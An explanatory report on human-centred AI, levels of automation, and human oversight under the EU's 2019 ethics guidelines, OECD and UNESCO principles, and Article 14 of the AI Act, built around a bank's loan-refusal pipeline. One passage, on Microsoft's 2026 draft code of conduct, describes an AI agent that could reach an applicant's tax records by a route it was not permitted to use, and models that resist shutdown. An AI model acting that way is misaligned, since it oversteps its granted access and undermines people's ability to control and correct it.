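# Human-centred AI in ethical guidelines and regulation, and whether end-to-end automation conflicts with it

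## Background: human-centred AI, degrees of automation and human agency

Human-centred artificial intelligence is the principle that AI should serve people's interests and rights and leave them able to understand, direct and overrule it. Governments, companies and universities all use the term, though European Union texts usually use "human-centric" instead. The principle is hardest to uphold when software takes over work that people used to do, because someone who no longer does the work may also lose the ability to understand or change its outcome. People disagree about whether automation itself causes this loss or only some ways of automating do.

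### Two uses of the term

Among designers, human-centred AI is a way of building systems around the people who will use them. *Building Symbiotic Artificial Intelligence* (Calvano, Curci and colleagues, 2025) places it at the intersection of AI research and human-computer interaction, the study of how people work with computers. Developers who follow it involve end users in designing and testing a system, and judge the result by whether those users can reach their own goals with it safely and reliably. *Defining Human-Centered AI* (Schmager, Pappas and Vassilakopoulou, 2023), a literature review, identifies two ideas as especially important: augmentation, which means using AI to enhance what people can do instead of replacing them, and control, which means governing AI systems so that they operate ethically and safely. The definition has stayed loose, so the same three researchers published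 a second review, *Understanding Human-Centred AI* (2025), to clarify it.

In politics, "human-centred AI" means a commitment to dignity and rights. In *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the European Commission called AI a tool that must serve people, with human well-being as the ultimate aim. It linked that aim to the EU's founding values, including human dignity, democracy, equality and the rule of law. It also wanted AI applications to enhance people's abilities and "not replace them".

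Scholars disagree about how far apart the two uses are. Calvano and colleagues left "human-centred" out of their search terms when they searched the literature on the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on artificial intelligence, because they read the Act as treating "human-centred" and "human-centric" as different approaches. They describe the Act as considering people "in all their dimensions and not as mere users". By contrast, *The European commitment to human-centered technology* presents the Act as a democratic call for human-centred AI and derives from it a research agenda for designers of such systems.

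The disagreement is partly about words, but the design and political uses of "human-centred" also differ in substance. For example, loan officers use a bank's credit software, while applicants never do. A design team could satisfy every officer and still leave an applicant with a refusal that nobody can explain to her. Only the political use of the term clearly counts that as a failure.

### A pipeline, from loan application to refusal letter

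A pipeline is the chain of steps from collecting data to a result or decision. For example, when a woman applies for a loan on a bank's website, the form records her income, job and address, and software fetches her credit history. Another program puts these data into a standard format and fills in missing values. The bank's statistical model, fitted to the records of earlier borrowers, then estimates the probability that she will not repay. If the estimate is 9 per cent and the bank lends only below 6 per cent, the software records a refusal, then writes and sends the letter.

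*Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently performing a function that a human used to perform. End-to-end automation applies this to every step of the pipeline, so no person makes a choice between the input (here the form) and the result (the letter).

People still shaped the refusal by choosing which past borrowers the model would learn from, deciding how to fill in a missing payslip, and setting the limit at 6 per cent. They made these choices months earlier and for all applicants at once. So whether a pipeline counts as automated "end to end" depends on where one considers it to begin. This bank has automated how it handles applications but not how it builds the model. Software that also built the model would automate some of the analysts' work as well.

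### Levels and stages of automation

Most systems lie between wholly manual and wholly automatic. The best-known scale for that range comes from undersea engineering. In *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) reviewed how people remotely control underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. They paid particular attention to supervisory control, in which an operator gives the machine a task, watches it work alone for a while, and steps in when necessary. They distinguished ten levels of automation to show designers their options. Later writers mostly cite these levels in a condensed form, which the table paraphrases and applies to the bank.

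| Level | What the computer does | In the bank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | An officer reads the file and decides |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Software shows every loan the bank could offer |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It shows the full loan, a smaller loan and refusal |
| 4 | Suggests one option | It recommends refusal |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if a person approves | The officer clicks "confirm" and the letter goes out |
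| 6 | Carries it out unless a person vetoes it in time | The letter goes out at five o'clock unless the officer stops it |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs a person | The officer receives a list of the day's refusals |
| 8 | Acts, and informs a person who asks | The officer can look a refusal up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs a person only if its own rules call for it | Software reports only the refusals it classes as unusual |
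| 10 | Acts without informing anyone | Nobody at the bank sees the refusals |

End-to-end automation starts at level 7, because from that level up the software acts before anyone at the bank can choose. Level 6 is hard to classify, because an officer who lets the deadline pass may have considered the case and agreed, or may not have looked at it.

A single number cannot show which parts of a task are automated. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore divides a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can set a different level of automation for each. The bank described above automates all four. A second bank might use the same software to fetch the credit history and calculate the 9 per cent, then have an officer decide independently before the system sends the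 letter. Every stage except deciding is then fully automated. At a third bank, an officer interviews every applicant and types in what she learns, and the model decides. Saying that the second or third bank "uses automated lending" is unclear unless the stage is named.

Parasuraman and colleagues wanted an objective basis for choosing what to automate and how far, because automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". Their main criteria are the operator's mental workload, situation awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action are secondary. These are engineering criteria, and an applicant's right to an explanation would enter only indirectly, as one of the consequences of a wrong action. The ten-level scale is also limited because it defines human control as falling when automation rises. The computer scientist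 Ben Shneiderman later proposed treating the two as separate dimensions.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports an experiment with a control task that kept changing as people worked on it. Performance was significantly worse when person and system generated the options jointly than when either did so alone. When the system took over the choice among the options, operators had a lighter workload and were more aware of the situation, though performance improved only slightly. These results come from one laboratory task and may not hold in a bank, but they are a reason not to assume that adding a person to a step always helps, or that an operator who gives up the choice always understands less of what is going on.

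### In the loop, on the loop, in command

Policy documents usually describe people's position relative to a "loop" rather than using the ten levels. The loop is the cycle in which a system takes in data and produces a decision. A human is in the loop if she can intervene in each decision cycle, like an officer who can change any refusal before the bank sends it. A human is on the loop if she helps design the system and monitors it in operation without acting on each decision, like a risk manager who sees the refusal rate climb and halts the software. People are in command if they oversee the system's overall activity and effects and decide whether, when and how to use it, like the bank's board when it approves the model for car loans but not for mortgages.

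The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI*, which an expert group drafted in 2019, list human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-in-command approaches as ways to secure oversight. In its own paper that year, the Commission added that, other things being equal, the less oversight a human can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs. A system may therefore run with little human intervention, provided that it has more testing and stricter governance. This is in tension with the aim that AI should not replace people's abilities, which, taken literally, would count against most automation.

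These terms have well-known weaknesses. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, trace their history and examine the ethical assumptions that came with them. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to the ethics of military AI, objects that many who say "in the loop" never define which loop they mean. The bank has at least two loops, one in which it decides each application and another in which it revises the model each year and resets its limit. An officer who can change any single refusal may not have attended the meeting that set the limit at 6 per cent.

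### Participation and approval

The labels also don't specify what a person in the loop does. Suppose the applicant picks fruit in summer, works little in winter, and applies in February. One officer sees her application before the model has scored it. He notices that the form asked for last month's income, asks her for a year of payslips, and enters the average. He might also decide that a smaller loan would suit her better. The model may then never produce the figure of 9 per cent. This is participation, which means that a person sets aims or makes choices during the work, while these can still change the result.

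His colleague at another branch sees a screen with a name, "9 per cent", "refuse" and two buttons. This is approval, in which a person accepts or rejects an output that a machine has already finished. She is free to reject it, but she would then have to defend her own judgement against a number. The screen shows nothing about the winter, and she has had no occasion to form that judgement.

Both officers are in the loop, and the bank's records might list both decisions as made by staff. On the ten-level scale, levels 2 to 4 allow participation, level 5 is approval, and level 6 treats silence as approval. One way to distinguish participation from approval in practice is to ask how another competent officer could have changed the result. If the only way was to press the other button, the officer is an approver.

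Limiting the human role to approval has advantages. It treats applicants more evenly than a dozen officers with different views on seasonal work would, and a reviewer with the file, enough time and real authority can catch a gross error. If she can also reopen the file and ask for the payslips, she has begun to participate in the decision, whatever her job title. An officer who participates from the start may still do so badly or with prejudice.

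### Whose agency?

People stand to lose agency when their participation is reduced to approval or removed altogether. Kandikatla and Radeljić (2025) define human agency as the capacity of individuals to make informed decisions, and hold that AI systems should actively preserve and reinforce it. This report needs a wider definition that also includes the capacity to form aims and to change an outcome. An applicant may know exactly why the bank refused her, for example, but have no way to change the decision.

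It matters whose agency is meant, because a pipeline involves at least four parties. The operator is the loan officer, who works with the system daily. The analyst chose the data, the model and perhaps the limit. The affected person is the applicant. The public decides, through elections and laws, whether banks may score people this way and what kinds of data they may use.

Bank officers and applicants can gain or lose agency independently of each other. A bank that replaces its officers with software takes agency from the officers. But an applicant may have more agency than she had under an officer who never explained himself, if the software gives her the reasons for a refusal and lets her correct a wrong entry within the hour. An officer with complete discretion has plenty of agency but may leave the applicant with none.

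Writers on human-centred AI most easily overlook the public. *Making sense of the human in human-centered AI*, a critical study of prominent texts in the field, finds that they appeal to "the human" without examining what they mean by it, and identifies individualism as one of five traits that shape their picture of the human. Drawing on the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, it argues that human existence is essentially political. At a bank, for example, better screens for officers and clearer letters for applicants would not give anyone a say in whether the bank should judge people by their postcode.

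### The question, and three versions of the conflict

End-to-end automation conflicts with human-centred AI if removing people from the steps of a pipeline also removes what the principle protects. Evidence can help determine whether this happens in a given pipeline. This involves identifying the party concerned, establishing what that party could understand, direct and overrule while people still did the steps, and checking what remains after automation. The comparison has to use the process as it actually worked before automation. For example, where officers turned away seasonal workers out of habit and gave no reasons, applicants had little agency to lose.

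The claim that end-to-end automation conflicts with human-centred AI can mean several things. One is that the law requires a person at a step that the pipeline automates. Whether it does depends on statutes and court rulings, and can differ between countries and kinds of decision. Depending on the law's wording, a bank might comply by having an officer sign three hundred loan refusals a day.

The practical question is whether people can follow and stop a system that does all the steps itself. Calvano and colleagues treat on-the-loop oversight as the precondition for intervention, which in their view guarantees that AI assists decisions and does not drive them. The Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term "Human on the Loop"* gives reasons to doubt that guarantee: people who supervise largely autonomous machines grow bored or distracted, and many systems work too fast and on too large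 a scale for anyone to challenge them in time. Speed is less of a problem for a loan decision, which can usually wait a day, but boredom applies almost as much. If supervisors of loan systems do lose attention in this way, putting a supervisor back into the pipeline may restore very little human control, and only experiments and the records of real systems can show how much.

A moral conflict could remain even if the pipeline is lawful and people can stop it. The bank may owe the fruit picker a decision by someone her explanation could have swayed, even if the model predicts repayment better than any officer. In that case, she loses something when software decides, even if it makes no mistake. Or the bank may owe her only a correct decision, with reasons and a way to contest it, in which case nobody loses anything when software takes over a step that people did badly. Error rates cannot settle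 which view is right, but they can show how many loans would be wrongly refused under each.

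## The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines and the principles that followed

In June 2018 the European Commission set up a High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, with 52 members from universities, companies and civil society, and asked it for ethics guidelines. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, explains that the Commission did this because several EU countries, and others such as Japan, Canada and Singapore, were already working on their own principles, and a company selling across the single European market could not tell which ones to follow. Smuha, who coordinated the group, recounts that it published a draft in December 2018 and received more than 500 comments. It presented the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, which are voluntary, on 8 April 2019.

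### From human dignity to a checklist

The experts start from human dignity. In their human-centric approach, every human being has a unique moral status that nobody can take away, and AI should serve humanity and the common good, with the goal of improving human welfare and freedom. They derive four principles from the EU's fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, which means that people can find out what a system is for and why it reached a decision. The principles lead to seven requirements, the first of which is "human agency and oversight". Each comes with questions that developers can ask about their own systems.

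An AI system can improve people's welfare without giving them more freedom. A model that predicts repayment better than any loan officer might improve applicants' welfare, because fewer of them would take on debts they cannot repay, but it would give them no more say than before. The experts wrote that user autonomy must be central to how a system functions. When the European Commission endorsed the seven requirements on the same day, it made "the overall wellbeing of the user" central instead, although it also said that AI should not "decrease, limit or misguide human autonomy". A fully automated system that serves people well meets the Commission's wording more easily than the experts'.

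### Respect for human autonomy

Under this principle, people who interact with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination" over themselves and be able to take part in democracy. AI systems should not unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd people, but should strengthen their cognitive, social and cultural skills. Designers who divide tasks between people and machines should leave "meaningful opportunity for human choice". The experts conclude from this that people must oversee the work processes in AI systems. AI should also support people at work and help create meaningful jobs.

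The word "unjustifiably" implies that an AI system may sometimes subordinate people with good reason. The experts don't say what would count as a good reason. They accept that autonomy can conflict with the prevention of harm, and give the example of predictive policing, which may reduce crime but can require surveillance that restricts people's liberty. They don't rank the two principles. They ask for accountable deliberation in each case, and exclude only a few absolute rights, such as dignity, from the balancing.

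The principle also doesn't specify whose choice must remain, for example that of a bank's officers, its board or its applicants. The group's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, 2018) was clearer. It gave consumers and users the right to decide whether AI should make decisions about them, to opt out and to withdraw. The final version no longer lists these rights under autonomy. Its transparency requirement includes a weaker provision, that people should have the option of dealing with a human instead of an AI system where their fundamental rights require it. A general right to opt out would have obliged every company that automated a process end to end to keep a manual version running as well.

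### Human agency and oversight

The first requirement has three parts. If a system could harm fundamental rights, its developers should assess that risk before they build the system, ask whether they can reduce or justify the risk, and set up a way for outsiders to report problems later.

The guidelines' section on human agency says that users should have the knowledge and tools to understand a system "to a satisfactory degree" and, where possible, to challenge it. It says the key to this is users' right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing when it has legal or similarly significant effects. The right comes from EU data protection law, which grants it to the person whose data an organisation processes. In everyday language, "users" would include a loan officer who works with a system but not the applicant it assesses. Because the guidelines use the word for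 both, it is hard to tell which of them should be able to understand and challenge the system.

The third part, on human oversight, covers the arrangements that let people monitor a system, intervene in it and stop it. The experts say that intervention in every decision cycle is "in many cases" neither possible nor desirable. They give no examples there, but a spam filter is one. Nobody could check every message before the filter sorts it, and most people would not want a stranger to read their mail. People can still monitor the filter's error rate or decide to switch it off, and both count as oversight under the guidelines. So the human-centric premise, as the EU's experts understood it in 2019, does not require a person at any step of a pipeline while it runs.

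Where oversight is weaker, the guidelines, like the Commission, call for more testing and stricter governance. Other parts of the guidelines suggest what this involves. Developers should log the data and the decisions so that errors can be traced, auditors should be able to examine the system, and people who suffer an unjust outcome should have access to redress. The system should also have a fallback plan. If it runs into difficulty, it might switch from a statistical method to fixed rules, or ask a human operator before continuing. The extent of the safeguards a system needs depends on what is at stake. The Commission contrasts an AI application that recommends an unsuitable book with one that misdiagnoses a cancer.

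This exchange of oversight for testing is only partly convincing. The experts want oversight to keep an AI system from undermining human autonomy and to prevent other harm. Testing can help prevent other harm, sometimes better than a tired supervisor would, but it does little to protect autonomy. Even if the bank tests its model on a million past loans and finds it very accurate, the seasonal fruit picker still can't explain to anyone why she has no income in February. Redress could help her, provided that a person with the power to change the decision hears her case.

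The questions at the end of the guidelines are more concrete than the principles. They cover who the "human in control" is, when and with what tools that person can intervene, whether there is a stop button or a procedure for safely aborting an operation, and what the organisation has done to prevent overreliance on the system. Organisations tested the questions until December 2019, and the group presented a revised list in July 2020. The European Commission describes it as a self-assessment checklist for developers and deployers. A bank that answers honestly might find that nobody controls its refusals, but the bank itself decides whether that is acceptable.

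### Japan, the OECD and UNESCO

A Japanese government council completed its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI* in March 2019, a few weeks before the European guidelines came out. Both documents refer to dignity, fundamental rights and the aim of expanding people's abilities, but they differ on replacing labour. The council hoped that AI would help with Japan's ageing population and shortage of workers, so it says openly that AI can replace part of human labour. It worries that people will rely on AI too much or that someone will use AI to manipulate their decisions, and it wants education to help prevent both. It also says people should "judge and decide for themselves how to use AI". That advice suits people who choose to use AI, but it offers little to someone when a system they did not choose rejects their application, though the council asks elsewhere for fairness and appropriate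 explanations.

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted its AI Principles in May 2019. Under the principles, those who develop and operate AI should provide safeguards "such as capacity for human determination", suited to the context and the state of the art. The 2024 revision changed this phrase to "capacity for human agency and oversight", matching the name of the EU experts' first requirement. The new wording is slightly weaker, because someone can oversee a process without determining its outcome. But the revision also added that people should be able to override a system, repair it or take it out of service safely if it risks causing undue harm or behaves in undesired ways. Under both versions, people whom a system affects adversely should be able to challenge the result.

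UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, went furthest. Its member states adopted the *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* in November 2021, with a section on "human oversight and determination". States should ensure that they can always attribute responsibility for any stage of an AI system's life to a person or an existing legal entity. Oversight includes "inclusive public oversight" as well as supervision by individuals. People may choose to rely on AI because it works well, and may cede control in limited contexts, but the choice and the ultimate responsibility remain theirs. A human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible, hard to reverse or a matter of life and death.

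| Text | What people must be able to do | Limit on full automation |
|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines (2019) | Users understand the system and, where possible, challenge it; overseers can intervene in single decisions, in the design, or in whether to use the system at all | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person |
| Japan (2019) | People decide for themselves how to use AI | None stated |
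| OECD (2019, revised 2024) | Those who run a system can override, repair or withdraw it; people it affects adversely can challenge the result | None stated |
| UNESCO (2021) | States can trace responsibility to a person or legal entity; the public takes part in oversight | Irreversible, hard-to-reverse and life-and-death decisions |

No text in the table forbids end-to-end automation in general. The EU and UNESCO texts restrict it for certain decisions, but their criteria differ. A loan refusal might well fall under the EU guidelines because it significantly affects the applicant, but UNESCO's rule would probably not cover it, since the applicant can try again next month or go to another bank. UNESCO's rule is more likely to cover an eviction, which is much harder to reverse.

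Neither text specifies how much a person must contribute to a decision to have made it. UNESCO's "final human determination" could mean participation or mere approval. UNESCO also insists on responsibility, but that doesn't settle the question, because a bank can take full legal responsibility for ten thousand refusals that no employee has seen.

### Two texts from 2026

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies advises the Commission, and its 2018 statement on AI was the first theoretical input for the expert group's guidelines, according to Smuha. On 16 November 2026, it published a joint statement with the Commission's Group of Chief Scientific Advisors, *The next phase of artificial intelligence* (Ethics Advice Mechanism, 2026). The two groups argue that "traditional guard rails no longer suffice" because AI systems are becoming more capable and acting more autonomously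 while people and institutions grow more dependent on them. They want the EU to keep and enforce its existing laws and let regulation evolve with the technology. They say lower-risk applications may spread faster, but deployments that are high-risk, highly autonomous or difficult to reverse need "stronger testing, human oversight and effective safeguards".

In 2019 the EU's experts treated testing as a way to make up for weak oversight. The advisers now ask for more testing and more oversight of highly autonomous systems, which is stricter but stops short of a ban. A system in which a person intervened at every step would hardly be highly autonomous, so the stronger oversight presumably has to come from people who monitor the system or decide whether to use it.

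The advisers also consider the public's agency, which the 2019 requirement mentions only briefly. They want Europe to be able to evaluate AI systems independently of the companies and non-European actors that develop them. A parliament that has to rely on a developer's own tests would struggle to decide whether banks or welfare offices may use the product.

The statement is less specific about the people at either end of a single decision. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency* (2026), a commentary by a small educational institute in Texas, asks whose agency the advisers mean. It describes an invented housing clerk who oversees a tool that ranks applicants. She may move any name on the list, but she has forty minutes for two hundred names, or twelve seconds for each, and cannot see what the ranking left out. The applicants have no way to speak to her. The example is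 not evidence of how housing offices work, but it shows that an office could promise human oversight, give a clerk the power to overrule the tool, and still leave both her and the applicants with very little influence.

Microsoft's draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* of September 2026 instead concerns how the models themselves should behave. The 37-page draft is about keeping people in meaningful control of very advanced AI (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). It applies to the models that Microsoft builds in-house (Gibson, 2026, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*). Mustafa Suleyman, who heads the company's AI division, told Reuters it was a constitution of sorts for future models (Deccan Chronicle, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control*).

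Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, as THE Journal reported in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must accept shutdown, and must fail at a task rather than work around the rules. Suppose a bank asks an AI agent, a system that carries out many steps with software tools, to complete an applicant's file, but the agent does not have permission to open her tax records. It should stop and report that it could not finish, even if it could get into the database another way.

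This is a more definite instruction than anything in the 2019 guidelines, and someone could test whether a model follows it. *Humanist AI in practice* (Microsoft AI, 2026) opened the draft to public consultation before Microsoft had trained any model on it, so there are no results to judge. Microsoft intends a revised version to guide development from 2027. The code also protects only a narrow kind of agency. An obedient model leaves the bank in control of the software, but the bank can use that control to automate every refusal, and the fruit picker gains nothing from a model that doesn't resist being switched off.

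### Is the principle too vague?

Some of the sharpest criticism of the 2019 guidelines came from Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and member of the expert group. In a newspaper article extracted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he calls the result "a compromise of which I am not proud", though he still considers it the best text on the subject in the world. He considers "trustworthy AI" to be "conceptual nonsense" because only people can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He also called the whole exercise "ethics washing", by which he meant that companies support ethical debates to delay binding law.

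Metzinger had helped to draw up "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never permit. By his account, they included lethal autonomous weapons, state scoring of citizens and, in principle, AI that people can no longer understand and control. Industry representatives and some other members insisted on dropping the phrase "red lines", and the published guidelines discuss "critical concerns" instead. If the guidelines had kept the red line on AI that people can no longer understand and control, they would have ruled out some end-to-end automation.

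AlgorithmWatch, an organisation that studies automated decision-making, responded to the 2018 draft in *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework*. The response also reports complaints that business interests dominated the group and that its members, working in 14 parallel subgroups, had too little time to deliberate. The Commission called ethical AI "a win-win proposition" and wanted European companies to gain a competitive advantage from a "brand of human-centric, trustworthy AI". These commercial aims don't discredit the guidelines, because a rule can benefit both businesses and citizens. But "win-win" offers little guidance on the cases that matter here, in which a company would save money by removing the person who could have heard an appeal.

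Other critics object to the word "human" itself. Olivia Guest, a cognitive scientist, argues in *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) that AI is necessarily centred on humans, because we call an artefact AI when it appears to do human cognitive work. One of Guest's examples is the alarm clock, which replaced people paid to wake workers by knocking on their windows. If every AI system involves human thinking in this way, a buyer or regulator learns nothing about a product from the label. Guest proposes asking what happens to the human work, and distinguishes harmful displacement, neutral replacement and beneficial enhancement. The earlier complaint that prominent texts on human-centred AI never examine their picture of "the human" raises a similar problem, since an appeal to humans in general can hide the fact that officers, applicants and shareholders want different things.

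The principle is broad enough that two readers could quote the 2019 guidelines accurately and still disagree about the bank's automatic refusals. One could approve them because the bank tests the model thoroughly, the board can switch it off and applicants can appeal. The other could reject them because, as the Commission put it, AI should enhance people's abilities, "not replace them".

Defenders of the guidelines reply that principles should be general, and that laws and technical standards give them content later. Courts have worked for centuries with loose terms such as "reasonable care", clarifying them case by case. Smuha writes that the expert group added practical questions to its principles to avoid "an empty PR-exercise". The Commission pointed out in 2019 that existing EU law on safety, privacy and other matters already reflected several of the requirements. The EU's AI Act of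 2024 cited the guidelines in its preamble and, in Article 14, turned the request for human oversight into a legal duty for the makers of high-risk systems.

This reply largely answers the criticism that the principle is vague, at least in the EU. It is weaker against the criticism that the principle hides who benefits, because companies also supply many of the experts who write technical standards, and a law may protect the loan officer who uses the system more fully than the applicant. The reply also applies only where the law does. The AI Act treats credit scoring as high-risk, so the bank must comply with the Act's strict requirements. A company that automates the analysis of its own sales figures usually has no such duties, and for its analysts the human-centric principle remains as open to interpretation as it was in 2019.

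## Article 14 of the EU AI Act: what human oversight must make possible

The AI Act is binding law, and its purposes under Article 1 are to improve the EU's internal market and to "promote the uptake of human-centric and trustworthy artificial intelligence", while protecting health, safety and fundamental rights and supporting innovation. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that legislators kept this wording when they amended it in 2026. The Act doesn't define "human-centric", so readers have to infer its meaning from the duties elsewhere in the Act. The most relevant duty for a pipeline that runs without people is human oversight, in Article 14.

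Article 14 applies only to high-risk AI systems. Some are regulated products or safety components of such products. The others are used for specific purposes in eight areas, including education, employment, essential services such as credit, and law enforcement. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) cites a Commission estimate that 5 to 15 per cent of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk.

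The Act divides duties between a system's provider and its deployer. The provider develops the system and markets it or puts it into service under its own name, and the deployer uses it. If a bank buys its credit model from a software company, the software company is the provider and the bank is the deployer. A bank that builds its own model is both.

### Article 14, paragraph by paragraph

The 2026 amendments did not change Article 14's five paragraphs, and the current text is on the European Commission's *Article 14* page. Under the first paragraph, providers must design high-risk systems, including their interfaces, so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. A software company therefore can't deliver a sealed model to a bank and leave the bank to work out how to supervise it. A careful review by the bank's board before launch is not enough either.

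Under Article 14(2), human oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. Human autonomy, the first principle of the 2019 guidelines, isn't a separate aim. Article 14 clearly covers a credit model that discriminates against women, because non-discrimination is a fundamental right. The gradual loss of loan officers' ability to judge applications matters only if it makes one of the listed risks worse.

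The third paragraph requires oversight to be commensurate with the system's risks, its level of autonomy and the context of use. In 2019 the EU's experts accepted weaker oversight if the system was tested more. The Act is stricter because it requires more oversight of more autonomous systems, and its articles on accuracy and robustness apply regardless. The provider can build the measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. For example, the software might hold every refusal close to the bank's limit until an officer has reviewed it, and the provider might instruct the bank to recheck a sample of the other refusals each week.

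The fourth paragraph lists five things the provider must enable the overseers to do, "as appropriate and proportionate". The table paraphrases them and applies them to the bank.

| Article 14(4) | What the overseer must be able to do | For an officer who oversees the credit model |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | She knows that the model learned from few seasonal workers, and notices if refusals double in a week |
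| (b) | Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output even when it is wrong | She knows that a figure on a screen can look more certain than it is |
| (c) | Interpret the output correctly | She knows what "9 per cent" estimates, and can see which data raised it |
| (d) | Decide in any particular situation not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output | She grants the loan although the model recommends refusal |
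| (e) | Intervene, or stop the system so that it halts in a safe state | She halts the software, and open applications wait for an officer |

These abilities cover the parts of the human-centred principle about understanding and overruling a system, but largely leave out directing it. A bank officer whose screen shows a name, a percentage and two buttons could have all five if she has good training, an explanation of the percentage and a way to halt the software. She would still have no part in deciding what the bank asks applicants, how it treats a missing payslip or where it sets its limit. A system can therefore satisfy Article 14 even if people only approve its decisions and don't help direct it.

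The fifth paragraph is stricter, but it covers only remote biometric identification, such as software that compares faces on camera footage with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it, so countersigning a colleague's check is not enough. The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. This is a large exception, since police and border forces are among the most likely users of the technology.

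### What the deployer has to add

Most of Article 14 is addressed to the provider, but the overseers work for the deployer. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training, and authority, as well as the necessary support" (quoted in Laux and Ruschemeier). The office that gave the invented housing clerk twelve seconds for each name might breach Article 26 if "support" includes enough time, which seems a natural reading. McClune (2026) makes a similar point in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, writing that the human in the loop "needs a real job".

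Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if it presents a serious risk, and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must inform their workers before introducing a high-risk system at work. When a system in one of the eight areas makes or helps make decisions about people, the deployer must tell those people. Article 86 lets people ask for an explanation of many such decisions. These last two duties let the fruit picker find out that software assessed her and what role it played, but neither obliges the bank to reconsider.

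### Does a person have to make the decision?

Article 14 does not prohibit AI from making final hiring decisions, even though recruitment is one of the Act's high-risk uses. Several passages in the Act suggest that high-risk systems may make final decisions. The definition of an AI system includes "decisions" among its possible outputs. The clause on automation bias applies "in particular" to systems that inform decisions "to be taken by natural persons", which implies that some high-risk systems leave no decision for a person to take. Where legislators did want people to confirm each result, in biometric identification, the Act explicitly requires it and specifies how many people must do so.

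Article 14 therefore allows an employer to let software reject applicants, provided that competent people can oversee the software and override or reverse its decisions. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the source of the right against solely automated decisions in the 2019 guidelines, may still prohibit this. A person may therefore have to make the final hiring decision in some cases, but the AI Act does not require it.

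Article 14 is less clear about how much contact with individual cases the overseer needs. Suppose the software rejects 3,000 applicants overnight and emails all of them. In the morning a recruiter can reverse any rejection, but she doesn't know which ones to reverse. This probably doesn't satisfy Article 14. An employer could argue that it does, because she formally has the ability described in Article 14(4)(d). But the first paragraph requires that people can oversee the system "effectively", and they can't if they lack the information to use that ability. The employer could fix this without making the recruiter read 3,000 files, for example by flagging unusual applications for her and letting rejected applicants ask for a review.

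In Principle's legal commentary *Human oversight of AI systems* considers a system that decides on employees' pay rises under human-in-command oversight. The people in charge would only ensure that the system keeps to some defined level of parity, without reviewing individual decisions. This alone looks insufficient for Article 14, since overseers must be able to override the output "in any particular situation". The phrase "as appropriate and proportionate" leaves some room for the opposite view, and no court has yet decided the question.

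Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, also reads the article flexibly. In its non-binding guide to human oversight, AESIA (2025) agrees with the 2019 guidelines about the limits of intervening in every decision cycle. It also insists that the transfer of control to an AI system "cannot be total" and that a human must be present at some point in the process. A bank whose software handles every application, from the initial form to the decision letter, could meet that condition by having a supervisor monitor the refusal rate and hear complaints.

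### Exemptions, and why adding a person doesn't help

Some systems in the eight areas escape Article 14 because they do too little to influence a decision. Under Article 6(3), a provider may exempt its system from high-risk status if the system meets one of four conditions:

- It performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of a human activity that is already complete.
- It detects patterns in earlier decisions, or deviations from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the completed human assessment without proper human review.
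- It performs a task that is only preparatory to an assessment.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May, explain the limits of these conditions. Sorting school applications by the grade applied for is a narrow procedural task, but labelling documents as "useful" or "less useful" to the person deciding is not, because the label is already a judgement. Finding the relevant legal provisions for a benefits official is preparatory. According to the Commission, recommending an outcome in a specific case is not, because such a recommendation plays a decisive role in the decision.

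A system that profiles people cannot qualify for an exemption. Profiling means processing personal data automatically to evaluate something about a person, such as her economic situation or her performance at work. The bank's model does this when it predicts whether the applicant will repay, so it remains high-risk even if an officer at the bank decides every case herself.

According to the Commission's draft guidelines, a system's classification depends on its intended purpose, which human involvement cannot change. Human involvement can at most help to show that the system's task is narrow, preparatory or limited to improving finished human work. A provider therefore can't escape the high-risk rules by writing into the manual that an employee must click "confirm". Nor does full automation by itself make a system high-risk. A credit model that sends its own refusal letters is in the same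 class as one that only advises an officer. The difference matters only under Article 14(3), which ties the amount of oversight to the system's autonomy.

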